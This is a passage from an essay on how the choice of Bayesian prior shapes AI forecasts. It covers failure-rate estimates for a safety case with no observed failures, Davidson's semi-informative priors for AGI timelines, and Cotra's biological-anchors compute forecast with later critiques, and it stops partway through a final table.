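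With more than two competitors, a prior can also make the forecasts for two of them depend on who else is listed. Whelan asks that a prior treat all competitors alike, treat winning and losing alike, have a finite total, and give the same forecasts for two competitors when a third joins the list without competing. The Jeffreys prior fails the last requirement. Whelan calculates it for three competitors by assuming that every pair meets equally often, and the chance that A and B each win one of two comparisons then drops from 25% to 22%, even if the third never competes. Adding the third raises that chance under Whelan's maximum entropy prior, which is flat in the chance of winning when there are only two competitors.

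Whelan finds two kinds of prior that pass all four tests. Both draw each competitor's rating independently from the same distribution, which is normal in one and generalized logistic in the other. The generalized logistic prior has the same effect as adding an equal number of imaginary wins and losses against a fixed opponent. Neither prior sets the width of the distribution. If the ratings are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that A's rating exceeds B's by more than 3 is 1.7%. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 24%. An evaluator still has to judge how far apart the systems are likely to be, but can state that judgment as a single number and defend it with past ratings.

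### Several unknowns at once

When a model has several unknowns, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and Jeffreys's rule uses the square root of its determinant. Jeffreys saw at once that this can give poor estimates. If someone measures 100 objects twice each with an instrument whose error variance is unknown, the rule leads to an estimate of that variance that is, on average, about half the true value. To avoid this, Jeffreys departed from his rule and used a density proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error.

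*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives two examples of this problem. In the first, many unknown averages are each measured once with a standard error of 1. The Jeffreys prior is flat and works well for each average separately, but it can fail badly when the evaluator wants the mean of their squares. If all the true averages are zero, the squared measurements average about 1 because of the errors, and the flat prior adds another 1 for the uncertainty about each true value. With enough measurements, the evaluator becomes almost certain that the answer is 2, when it is 0. A very wide bell curve on each average, which many people consider a safe choice, gives virtually the same wrong answer.

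The other example has 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half an imaginary observation to every category, or 500 in all. The two categories that contain all the data then have a combined probability of only 0.8%. Adding a thousandth of an observation to each category instead gives them 75%.

Berger and colleagues know of no model with several unknowns for which they would recommend the joint Jeffreys rule. Reference priors avoid many of its problems by treating one unknown as the quantity of interest and handling the others in sequence. The prior then depends on which quantity is of interest, so two people with the same model and data may need different priors if one asks about an average and the other about a ratio.

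The joint rule can still be useful for estimation. If a system passes ten out of ten tasks of difficulty b, the ability that makes the data most probable is infinite. Multiplying the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior and maximizing the product gives a usable estimate, b + 3.0. The ability model is a form of logistic regression, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2023) reports a large computer experiment on logistic regression models with many unknowns. After a simple rescaling, the Jeffreys-prior estimates had little overall bias, even in cases where the ordinary estimates did not exist. But estimating from plenty of data is a different task from stating a belief before there is any.

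### Parameters that the data barely reach

Many scientific models have a few parameters that strongly affect the data and many more that hardly affect them. The joint Jeffreys prior weights each region of parameter space by its volume, with distance measured by how many standard deviations the predictions move. Suppose varying one parameter across its whole range moves the predictions by 0.001 standard deviations in one region and 0.0001 in another. The experiment could not detect either effect, but the prior gives the first region ten times the weight. With 25 such parameters, these ratios multiply across parameters.

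Abbott and Machta work through a simple case with one measurable parameter and 25 practically unmeasurable ones, whose effects grow in proportion to the measurable parameter. The Jeffreys prior for the measurable parameter is then proportional to that parameter's 25th power, which puts half the probability in the top 3% of the parameter's range.

They also fitted models with different numbers of unknown decay rates to the same 26 data points. Each model was a sum of exponential decays, like the fading signal from a mixture of radioactive materials. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 rates, it pulled the average prediction more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit, and the expected information from the experiment fell below 1 bit. A lognormal prior on each rate, which has no special theoretical justification, did better, although it also got worse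 as the number of rates grew.

More data would solve the problem in principle, but Abbott and Machta note that some parameter combinations commonly matter 10⁻¹⁰ times as much as the most important one, and that measuring them equally well would take 10²⁰ repetitions of the experiment. They recommend maximising the expected information for the amount of data that will be available. In their tests, increasing the number of rates from three to 26 hardly affected the result.

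The resulting prior is usually discrete, like the one for a single coin toss. Mattingly and colleagues accept that it will very probably exclude the true value and do not consider this a flaw, because they want a model as detailed as the data can support. Discreteness is a serious drawback for a forecaster who needs the chance that a quantity exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold slightly past one of the few permitted values changes the forecast by that value's entire weight, while moving it between two of them changes nothing.

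## Priors on unknown probabilities: failure rates and the arrival of AGI

Some tests yield only a count, such as the number of failures in 1,000 trial runs, and the unknown quantity is then a probability. Statisticians have three well-known default priors for it, which give nearly the same estimates once the record contains plenty of both outcomes. The estimates differ most when the event has never happened. AI forecasters often face this situation with events such as a dangerous failure that no test has produced, or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody has yet built.

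### Three default priors

Let θ be the chance that the event happens on each trial, and suppose it has happened s times in n trials.

| Prior | Density proportional to | Flat in | Chance of the event on the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | θ | (s + 1)/(n + 2) |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | The angle whose sine is √θ | (s + ½)/(n + 1) |
| Haldane | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | The log-odds of θ | s/n |

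Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, and the formula in its row is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. If the sun has risen on each of n days, the chance that it rises tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rule adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. The Jeffreys prior, calculated here for a fixed number of trials, adds half a trial of each kind. The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, adds none. Each prior is flat in a different variable, so we need a base measure before we can use maximum entropy to choose between them.

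Zabell (1989) traces the long history of criticism and defense of the rule of succession, and starts with a finite version that needs no continuous quantity. Suppose a batch contains N items, and every possible number of defective items from 0 to N is equally likely. If n items are inspected and all are sound, the chance that the next one is sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2), however large the batch is. But the chance that the whole batch is sound is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is small if the batch is much larger than the sample.

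Jaynes thought Laplace's rule conflicted with how scientists reason. A chemist finds an unlabelled jar, sees one small sample dissolve in water, and concludes that the rest of the compound will dissolve too. Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 3/4. With the Haldane prior, seeing one sample dissolve puts essentially all the weight on "always dissolves", which is close to what the chemist believes.

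### A population that learns nothing

Jaynes derived the Haldane prior from an invariance argument. He imagined a large population whose members hold different beliefs about θ because their newspapers have told them conflicting things. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone hears the same new piece of evidence, which is a times as probable if the event will happen as it is if the event won't.
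2. By Bayes' theorem, each person multiplies their odds, θ/(1 − θ), by a.
3. The population as a whole has learned nothing if the number of people with beliefs in any given range is the same as before. Jaynes took this as his definition of complete ignorance.
4. The distribution of odds must therefore stay the same when everyone's odds are multiplied by a, for every a.

Step 4 applies to the odds the same condition that gave dx/x for a change of unit. If x = θ/(1 − θ), then dx/x = dθ/(θ(1 − θ)), which is the Haldane prior.

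No real population could meet this condition. Evidence for the event raises everyone's θ, so in any finite group the median belief rises too. Only a weighting with an infinite total can stay the same after such a shift. Jaynes then merged the population into a single statistician estimating θ. That step also seems doubtful, because the spread of opinion among misinformed people need not match what one uninformed person should believe.

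Someone who starts with the Haldane prior and sees the event happen once and fail to happen once ends up with a uniform distribution over its probability. Jaynes concluded from this that the uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible. He considered the Haldane prior a "pre-prior" for someone who doesn't yet know this.

### A safety case with no failures

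Suppose a developer runs an AI system through 1,000 tests and sees no failures. A regulator wants to know the chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses. Assume that every test and every use has the same chance of failure, independent of the others.

The table includes log-uniform priors on the failure rate, which need a floor (a lowest possible rate) because their total would otherwise be infinite.

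| Prior on the failure rate | Chance, before testing, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Chance, after testing, that it is above 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 37% | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 16% | 97% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a million | 50% | 3.5% | 97% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a billion | 67% | 1.7% | 52% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a trillion | 75% | 1.1% | 34% |

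The second column explains much of the disagreement. An evaluator with the uniform prior starts out almost certain that the system fails more than once in 1,000 runs, and 1,000 tests without a failure only partly overcome that belief. An evaluator with a log-uniform prior and a floor of one in a billion already thinks, before any testing, that the system probably meets the standard.

Zabell's batch helps to explain the 99.9%, because the uniform prior makes zero failures across the 1,000 tests and the million uses together exactly as likely as 437,112 failures. The LessWrong post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this prior treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. It argues that the first range deserves more weight because many processes have probabilities in it, such as those that succeed only in rare edge cases.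 That seems right for failures of engineered systems, and it favours something like the log-uniform prior.

But the log-uniform prior requires a floor, and 1,000 clean tests provide almost no evidence about where to put it. Moving the floor from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the chance of a failure in a million uses from 97% to 34%. Both of the regulator's figures approach zero as the floor does.

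The Haldane prior has no floor. Even after 1,000 clean tests, the posterior has infinite total mass near θ = 0, so it isn't a probability distribution and can't answer either question. If we treat the prior as the limit of the log-uniform priors, we conclude after a single clean test that the system is certain never to fail. Jaynes welcomed this behaviour for the chemical, where one sample does tell a chemist about the rest, but a regulator could hardly accept it for an AI system.

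The choice of prior also affects how many tests the developer has to run. Suppose the regulator requires a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If no test fails, this takes about 3,000 tests under the uniform prior, 1,900 under the Jeffreys prior and 400 under the log-uniform prior with a floor of one in a billion. A developer who could choose the prior could therefore avoid most of the testing.

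The answers would be much closer together if one of the 1,000 tests had failed. The chance that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 would then be 74% under the uniform prior, 57% under Jeffreys and 37% under the log-uniform prior. The log-uniform prior's floor would no longer matter, and the Haldane prior would also give 37%.

An evaluator can also put some probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Haldane proposed such a prior in 1932, and Harold Jeffreys proposed much the same idea a year later. If half the probability is on zero and the rest is uniform, 1,000 tests without a failure raise the probability that the system can never fail to 99.9%. The chance of a failure in a million uses is then 0.1%, compared with 99.9% under the uniform prior alone. This could be reasonable for a failure that the system has no means of producing. Otherwise the evaluator needs a reason to think the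 rate is zero rather than just very small, because 1,000 clean tests are almost as likely at a rate of one in a billion as at zero.

### Laplace's rule and the arrival of AGI

The best-known use of these priors in AI forecasting is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is widely held to have begun at Dartmouth. Each year this person hears how much time, labour and computing power has gone into the research, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

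Davidson began with Laplace's rule, treating each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of 16 more failures is

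64.5/65 × 65.5/66 × … × 79.5/80

or 89.5%, so the chance of AGI falls to 10.5%. The Haldane prior gives no chance at all.

Davidson rejected the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors. The first two imply that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, and a 91% (uniform) or 82% (Jeffreys) chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a prior that starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. Davidson noted that under the Haldane prior, one failed year would make it certain that AGI never arrives.

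His second complaint was that the answer depended on the length of a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. After a long run of failures, the length of a trial makes little difference, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 20% with either one-year or one-month trials.

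*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) adapts the rule to events that unfold over time. If an event has not happened in T years, the adapted rule gives it a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years. For example, it gives an event that has not happened in 64 years a 20% chance of happening in the next 16.

A continuous version also shows the role of the base measure. Let λ be the yearly rate at which AGI might arrive, and weight the possible rates by λ^(v−1). After T years without AGI, the chance that it stays away for another t years is

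(T/(T + t))^v

Setting v to 1 gives 20%, the same as the uniform prior, and setting it to ½ gives 10.6%, close to the Jeffreys figure. Setting it to 0 gives dλ/λ, the measure that Jaynes derived by considering two observers with different clocks. Under this measure, an event that hasn't yet happened has no chance of ever happening, so the measure with the best symmetry argument is unusable here without a positive lower bound on the rate.

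### Semi-informative priors

Davidson replaced Laplace's rule with a more flexible family of priors, and set two of its numbers by judgment. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how slowly the forecaster moves away from that starting point. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

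N is 2 for both Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, but v is 1 for Laplace's rule and ½ for the Jeffreys prior. The forecaster also has to decide when the trials began and what counts as a trial.

To choose v, Davidson considered how strongly a forecaster should react to failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. If v is 0.1, the probability for the next year drops to 1/600, which he thought was far too large a change. If v is 10, it drops only to 1/105, which he thought too small. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the choice made little difference to his forecast.

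The first-trial probability mattered much more. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he took a 25% chance of success within a century as a conservative estimate, which implies a first-trial probability of about 1/300. An optimistic reading gave 1/50.
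- Technologies that transform work and society are rare. If there have been two in history, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130.
- Scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. If fewer than half a success is likely per decade across all ten, the figure should be below 1/100.
- Mathematicians had resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson considered this the best data and the least relevant comparison.

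He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The table uses yearly trials from 1956. The semi-informative rows use one virtual success, and the last column applies if nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

| Prior | AGI in the first ten years | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 91% | 20% | 12% |
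| Jeffreys | 82% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The same method would work for the safety case. Suppose similar systems have failed about once in 10,000 runs, and the evaluator uses that rate as the first-trial probability, with one virtual failure. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 is 0.002%, but the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 98.9%. The first probability is lower, and the second much higher, than under the log-uniform prior with a floor of one in a billion. The evaluator can defend this prior by pointing to the records of the other systems, but has no such evidence for the floor.

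The project made Davidson less willing to trust priors that appeal to "simplicity, symmetry, entropy maximization, or other theoretical virtues", and he recommended grounding a prior in reference classes where possible. His results support this advice for AGI, since the theoretical defaults implied absurd forecasts for the 1950s. But forecasters who use reference classes must still judge which past projects resemble AGI, and forecasts for 2036 still vary by a factor of six across his preferred range of first-trial probabilities.

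### What counts as a trial

Calendar years are only one way to measure effort. If Davidson had kept Laplace's rule but counted each year of work by one researcher as a trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 71% instead of 20%. The number of AI researchers was growing so fast that most of the trials up to 2036 still lay ahead. For example, if total researcher-years triple over a period, Laplace's rule gives about a two-thirds chance of success during that period.

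Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. Equal ratios of effort then contain the same number of trials, just as they get equal weight under a log-uniform base measure. He chose this definition because his uncertainty about the effort required covered many orders of magnitude, and because in a standard economic model of research, each 1% increase in total effort raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. With this definition, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. It rose to 15% when he instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

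For his final forecast, Davidson gave an initial weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any rule that had made AGI by 2020 likely. This gave a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%.

The weight on impossibility acts like Haldane's extra probability on exactly zero. Its effect depends on how likely the rest of the prior makes early success. With yearly trials and an initial weight of 20% on impossibility, 64 years of failure raise that weight to 23% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, but to 67% if it is 1/10. Davidson took the second result as a strong reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

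Epoch AI (2022), in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, gave a shorter explanation of the method. It justifies Laplace's rule in nearly the same way as Jaynes justified the uniform prior: someone who knows that a trial can either succeed or fail is in the position of having already seen one of each. For AGI this assumes that success is possible, which is part of what the forecaster wants to know. Epoch AI also stresses that the reference classes, together with the adjustments for other kinds of trial, do most of the work. (Its figure of 4% for Davidson's first-trial probability is a slip. That was his estimate for AGI by 2036 with yearly trials, and the first-trial probability behind it was 1/300.)

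### Objections to the model

The assumption of a constant chance of success drew the most criticism. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that technology improves over time, so AGI should become more likely each year. Other critics doubted that a "first trial" of AGI research is defined well enough to have a probability.

Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and tested how much it mattered. In one variant, researchers have to complete several independent tasks to reach AGI. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same, so only the timing changed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with 100. A variant in which the steps have to come in order gave similar results after the first few decades.

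These variants stay close to the original because they include no information about how many tasks remain. If the forecaster knew that three independent tasks were all still unsolved after 64 years, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and all three together a 0.8% chance. So Davidson's test shows that his forecast doesn't depend much on assuming a constant chance of success, provided the forecaster knows nothing about progress, which is the condition that critics who think they can see progress object to.

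One of the report's academic reviewers was concerned that a single probability can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown, although the difference may matter for decisions. The reviewer preferred a set of weighted priors and a decision rule that guards against serious regret. In his reply, Davidson accepted that combining the priors into one number suits people who maximise expected value but may not suit others. He gave the example of five equally weighted forecasts, only one of which has AGI arriving soon. Someone maximising expected value might then spend nothing on safety, while someone following a more cautious rule would spend something because that one forecast might be right.

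### The forecast at the end of 2026

Davidson's 8% applied to someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. He calculated that another five years without it would lower his central estimate for 2036 to 4.6%. In the yearly model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 similarly falls from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026.

These figures fall because the model counts each year as one more failure, whatever AI systems learned to do that year. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of what AI systems could do, and intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to revise. In 2021 he expected this evidence to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because systems were far from matching people at tasks such as conducting scientific research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of that research, so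 the same kind of evidence now supports earlier dates. Davidson's later economic model of AI development, which uses assumptions about how AI progresses, had a headline forecast of AGI by 2040.

A forecaster who quoted 2.6% today as an overall probability would be misusing the model. It can still be used for the narrower purpose of estimating how much the long wait for AGI should lower the probability of its arrival. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 70 failed years lower the next year's probability only to 1/370.

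## Priors on the computing power a capability requires

Davidson's forecast depended on what counted as a trial. Of his three definitions, the one based on growth in computing power gave the highest chance of AGI. Other forecasters estimate how much training compute an AI system would need to gain some capability, then ask when a developer could afford that much. Budgets are fairly easy to track, but the estimate of the compute requirement relies heavily on a prior.

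### Equal weight for every order of magnitude

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train and was far from matching human workers. That figure can serve as a lower limit on the computation needed to match them. For an upper limit, some forecasters use a rough estimate, such as 10⁴³, of all the operations that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a developer who could perform that much computation might produce it too. The two limits are 20 orders of magnitude apart.

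A log-uniform prior gives each order of magnitude a probability of 5%. The median requirement is then 10³³ operations, and there is a 20% chance that the requirement falls within the next four orders of magnitude, up to 10²⁷.

A prior that is flat in compute, by contrast, puts 90% of the probability in the top order of magnitude and gives a chance of about one in ten billion that the capability needs less than 10³³ operations. A forecaster who used it would be 99% sure that no method needs less than a hundredth of the compute required to repeat evolution. Hardly anyone believes that, which is one reason forecasters work with orders of magnitude.

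Another reason is that budgets tend to grow by a similar factor each year, so developers pass through orders of magnitude at a fairly steady pace. Forecasters usually count better algorithms as extra compute. If a new method needs a third of the operations for the same result, "effective compute" triples. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance that the requirement falls within a given year's growth is

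log₁₀(g) / 20

where g is the factor by which effective compute grows that year. Tenfold growth gives 5%, and doubling gives 1.5%. If growth stops, the chance falls to zero, however many years pass. The prior therefore concentrates probability in periods when spending on AI is rising quickly.

It also raises the chance of success after each failure, whereas Laplace's rule lowers it. If developers pass through six orders of magnitude without success, the chance for the next one rises from 5% to 1 in 14, or 7%. If they reach the last order of magnitude without success, the chance is 100%. The rise comes entirely from the fixed upper limit, because the same total probability is spread over fewer remaining orders of magnitude.

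### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based her estimates on biology and called each one an anchor. The table follows Epoch AI's summary of the report.

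| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
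| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these anchors suggests | – | 10% |

The evolution figure assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over about a billion years, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's.

The "horizon" is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each being the time a system takes to process as much data as a human does in a second. The horizon could be anything from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and she considered it the largest source of uncertainty. She divided this range into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000, and used a log-uniform prior within each band. She gave the bands weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, whereas a single log-uniform prior over the whole range would have given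 each about 22% of the 65% total weight on these anchors.

Her distribution was therefore far from a default prior. The anchors with medians from 10³² to 10³⁷ have 75% of the weight, while a log-uniform prior between 10²³ and 10⁴³ would give that range 25%.

To turn requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She assumed each trend would eventually level off. This gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

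### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 most forecasters expected much earlier dates. Scott Alexander reviewed the report that February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that its anchors had held up but its growth rates were too low. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. He attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress, where efficiency rose by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same rate, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year.

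Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 program, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet test their methods on it directly. Alexander notes that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

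John Crox's 2025 revision of Davidson's economic model, which Alexander uses as evidence, supports only part of this verdict, because it corrected the compute requirement as well as the growth rate. Faster growth in effective compute moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach a date of about 2030, Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, based on an estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

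*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) is more critical, arguing that estimating the requirement is the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each is within a factor of two or so of the truth. With five such guesses, the typical combined error is less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product, and averaging several such products hides the problem. Alexander had defended the average on the grounds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the more plausible ones in the middle. The essay replies that if a method produces absurd extremes, that is a reason to doubt its middle estimates too.

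David Schneider-Joseph identified a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI algorithms in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She had compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020.

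Nobody can know the true requirement until someone trains a transformative system. But the forecast's wide range of requirements did not make up for its narrow assumptions about growth. Alexander reports that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026, and he quotes Marius Hobbhahn's earlier warning that the model was overconfident because it treated growth rates as single values.

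Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". By then she was concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which her 2020 model did not include.

### The dispute over 10⁴³ operations

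Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole approach in a fictional dialogue. He argued that human researchers use computation so differently from evolution that an estimate of 10⁴³ operations for evolution has no bearing on AI. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

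In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to reject 10⁴³ as a median, but not to call it irrelevant, because humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He treated Cotra's estimates as soft upper limits on how long transformative AI would take, since someone might first find a route that needs less computation.

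In the comments under this reply, a critic asked what would change if repeating evolution took 10⁶⁰ operations instead of 10⁴³. Neither amount is within reach, since even 10⁴³ operations would take about a year on a computer that captured the whole energy output of a star.

A defender of the report answered that the probabilities depend on how far away the upper limit is. Each order of magnitude gets about 5% if the limit is 20 orders away, and about 2.5% if it is 40 away. The critic asked whether the defender would apply the same reasoning to any algorithm. The defender largely accepted the general rule: if 10⁴³ operations are enough for a task and 10²³ are not, then with no other information there is a 50% chance that 10³³ are enough, and the next four orders of magnitude should get 20%.

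The critic had several objections:

- For some simple problems, we know both the obvious method and the minimum possible cost, and nothing suggests that the best method lies halfway between them on a log scale.
- Programmers often find ways to make an algorithm ten times cheaper. Savings of many orders of magnitude usually come from a different kind of algorithm, and the cost of the old one says little about the cost of the new one.
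- The upper limit applies to brute-force evolution. Neural networks might stop improving at some scale and never reach AGI, so the limit does not apply to them.

The defender replied that the rule is only a starting point, which other evidence can often improve on. For example, finding the largest of a million numbers by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, but one pass through the list takes 999,999. Someone who knows the proof that no method based on comparisons can guarantee the answer with fewer doesn't need a default prior for the number required.

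The defender said that algorithmic improvements cutting the required computation from, say, 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁰ seemed routine in the problems they knew best, such as graph problems. Even a very slow algorithm shows that a problem can be solved, and its running time is often a useful guide to that of a very different method. The critic's third objection is the hardest to answer with a default prior, because an upper limit for one method is an upper limit for the task only if developers could use that method. Cotra partly allows for this by reserving 10% of the probability for requirements above all the anchors.

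Another commenter defended the upper limit with a thought experiment. Suppose governments ban training runs more than 10 times larger than today's, and someone then proves that a run 100 times larger would produce human-level AI. The proof should make people expect human-level AI sooner, even though the ban rules out a run that large, because further research might reduce the computing power required to a level the ban allows. The critic replied that tenfold reductions are common and that the example does not extend to factors of 10¹⁰ or more. This seems right, but it concerns only how to distribute the probability below 10⁴³, which presupposes that the upper limit has some relevance.

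The defender also overstated the rule's scope by saying it works equally well for the best result from one method, the best from any method people could discover in 100 years, and the best from a week's work. Each use might be reasonable on its own. But a century of research can't produce a worse best method than a week of research, so the century's requirement is never higher than the week's. If both requirements have the same log-uniform prior between the same limits, they must be equal, and the other 99 years or so of research would not lower the requirement. A forecaster has to decide which requirement the prior describes and set the limits to match.

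### A different rule for much larger numbers

The defender made one exception. If 2^(2^100) operations were enough for a task and 2^(2^10) were not, they would guess a median closer to 2^(2^50) than to 2^(2^99).

The log-uniform prior gives the second answer. It spreads probability evenly over the exponent, which here runs from 2^10 to 2^100. The midpoint is almost exactly 2^99, so the median is about 2^(2^99). To get a median near 2^(2^50), a forecaster has to spread probability evenly over the double logarithm, which is the logarithm of the exponent. This runs from 10 to 100, so its midpoint is 55 and the median is 2^(2^55).

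The exception therefore uses a different base measure from the log-uniform rule. The defender presumably made it because 2^(2^99) seemed far too close to the upper limit, just as 5 × 10⁴² does under a prior that is flat in compute. With even larger limits, the double logarithm would be open to the same objection, and a triple logarithm would look better. The defender had no rule for when to switch, except to recommend the log-uniform prior for numbers "on the order of" 10²⁰.

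Elsewhere in the exchange, they similarly conceded that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ than between 10²⁶ and 10³¹. Both ranges span five orders of magnitude, so a log-uniform prior covering both makes them equally likely. A prior that is flat in the double logarithm makes the lower range about twice as likely as the higher one.

Between 10²³ and 10⁴³ the two rules differ much less, because the upper exponent is less than twice the lower one. The chance that the next four orders of magnitude are enough is

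ln(27/23) / ln(43/23) ≈ 26%

compared with 20% under the log-uniform prior. The median falls from 10³³ to about 3 × 10³¹.

However, this result depends on the unit. Developers sometimes measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. In that unit the exponents run from about 3 to 23, and the chance rises from 26% to 41%. If the unit is GPT-3's training compute, the lower exponent is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity and the prior is improper. The log-uniform prior gives 20% in all three units, as the symmetry argument for it requires. One could argue that a single operation is the natural unit, but a forecaster who uses the double logarithm has to defend that choice too.

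### How much the scale and the limits matter

The table shows how each choice affects the dates, assuming that effective compute was 10²³ operations in 2020 and has grown at a constant rate since then. The growth rate is either the one Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson or the one he says occurred.

| Prior on the requirement | Chance that the next four orders of magnitude are enough | Median year at 3.6-fold growth | Median year at 10.7-fold growth |
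|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in compute, up to 10⁴³ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 2055 | 2039 |
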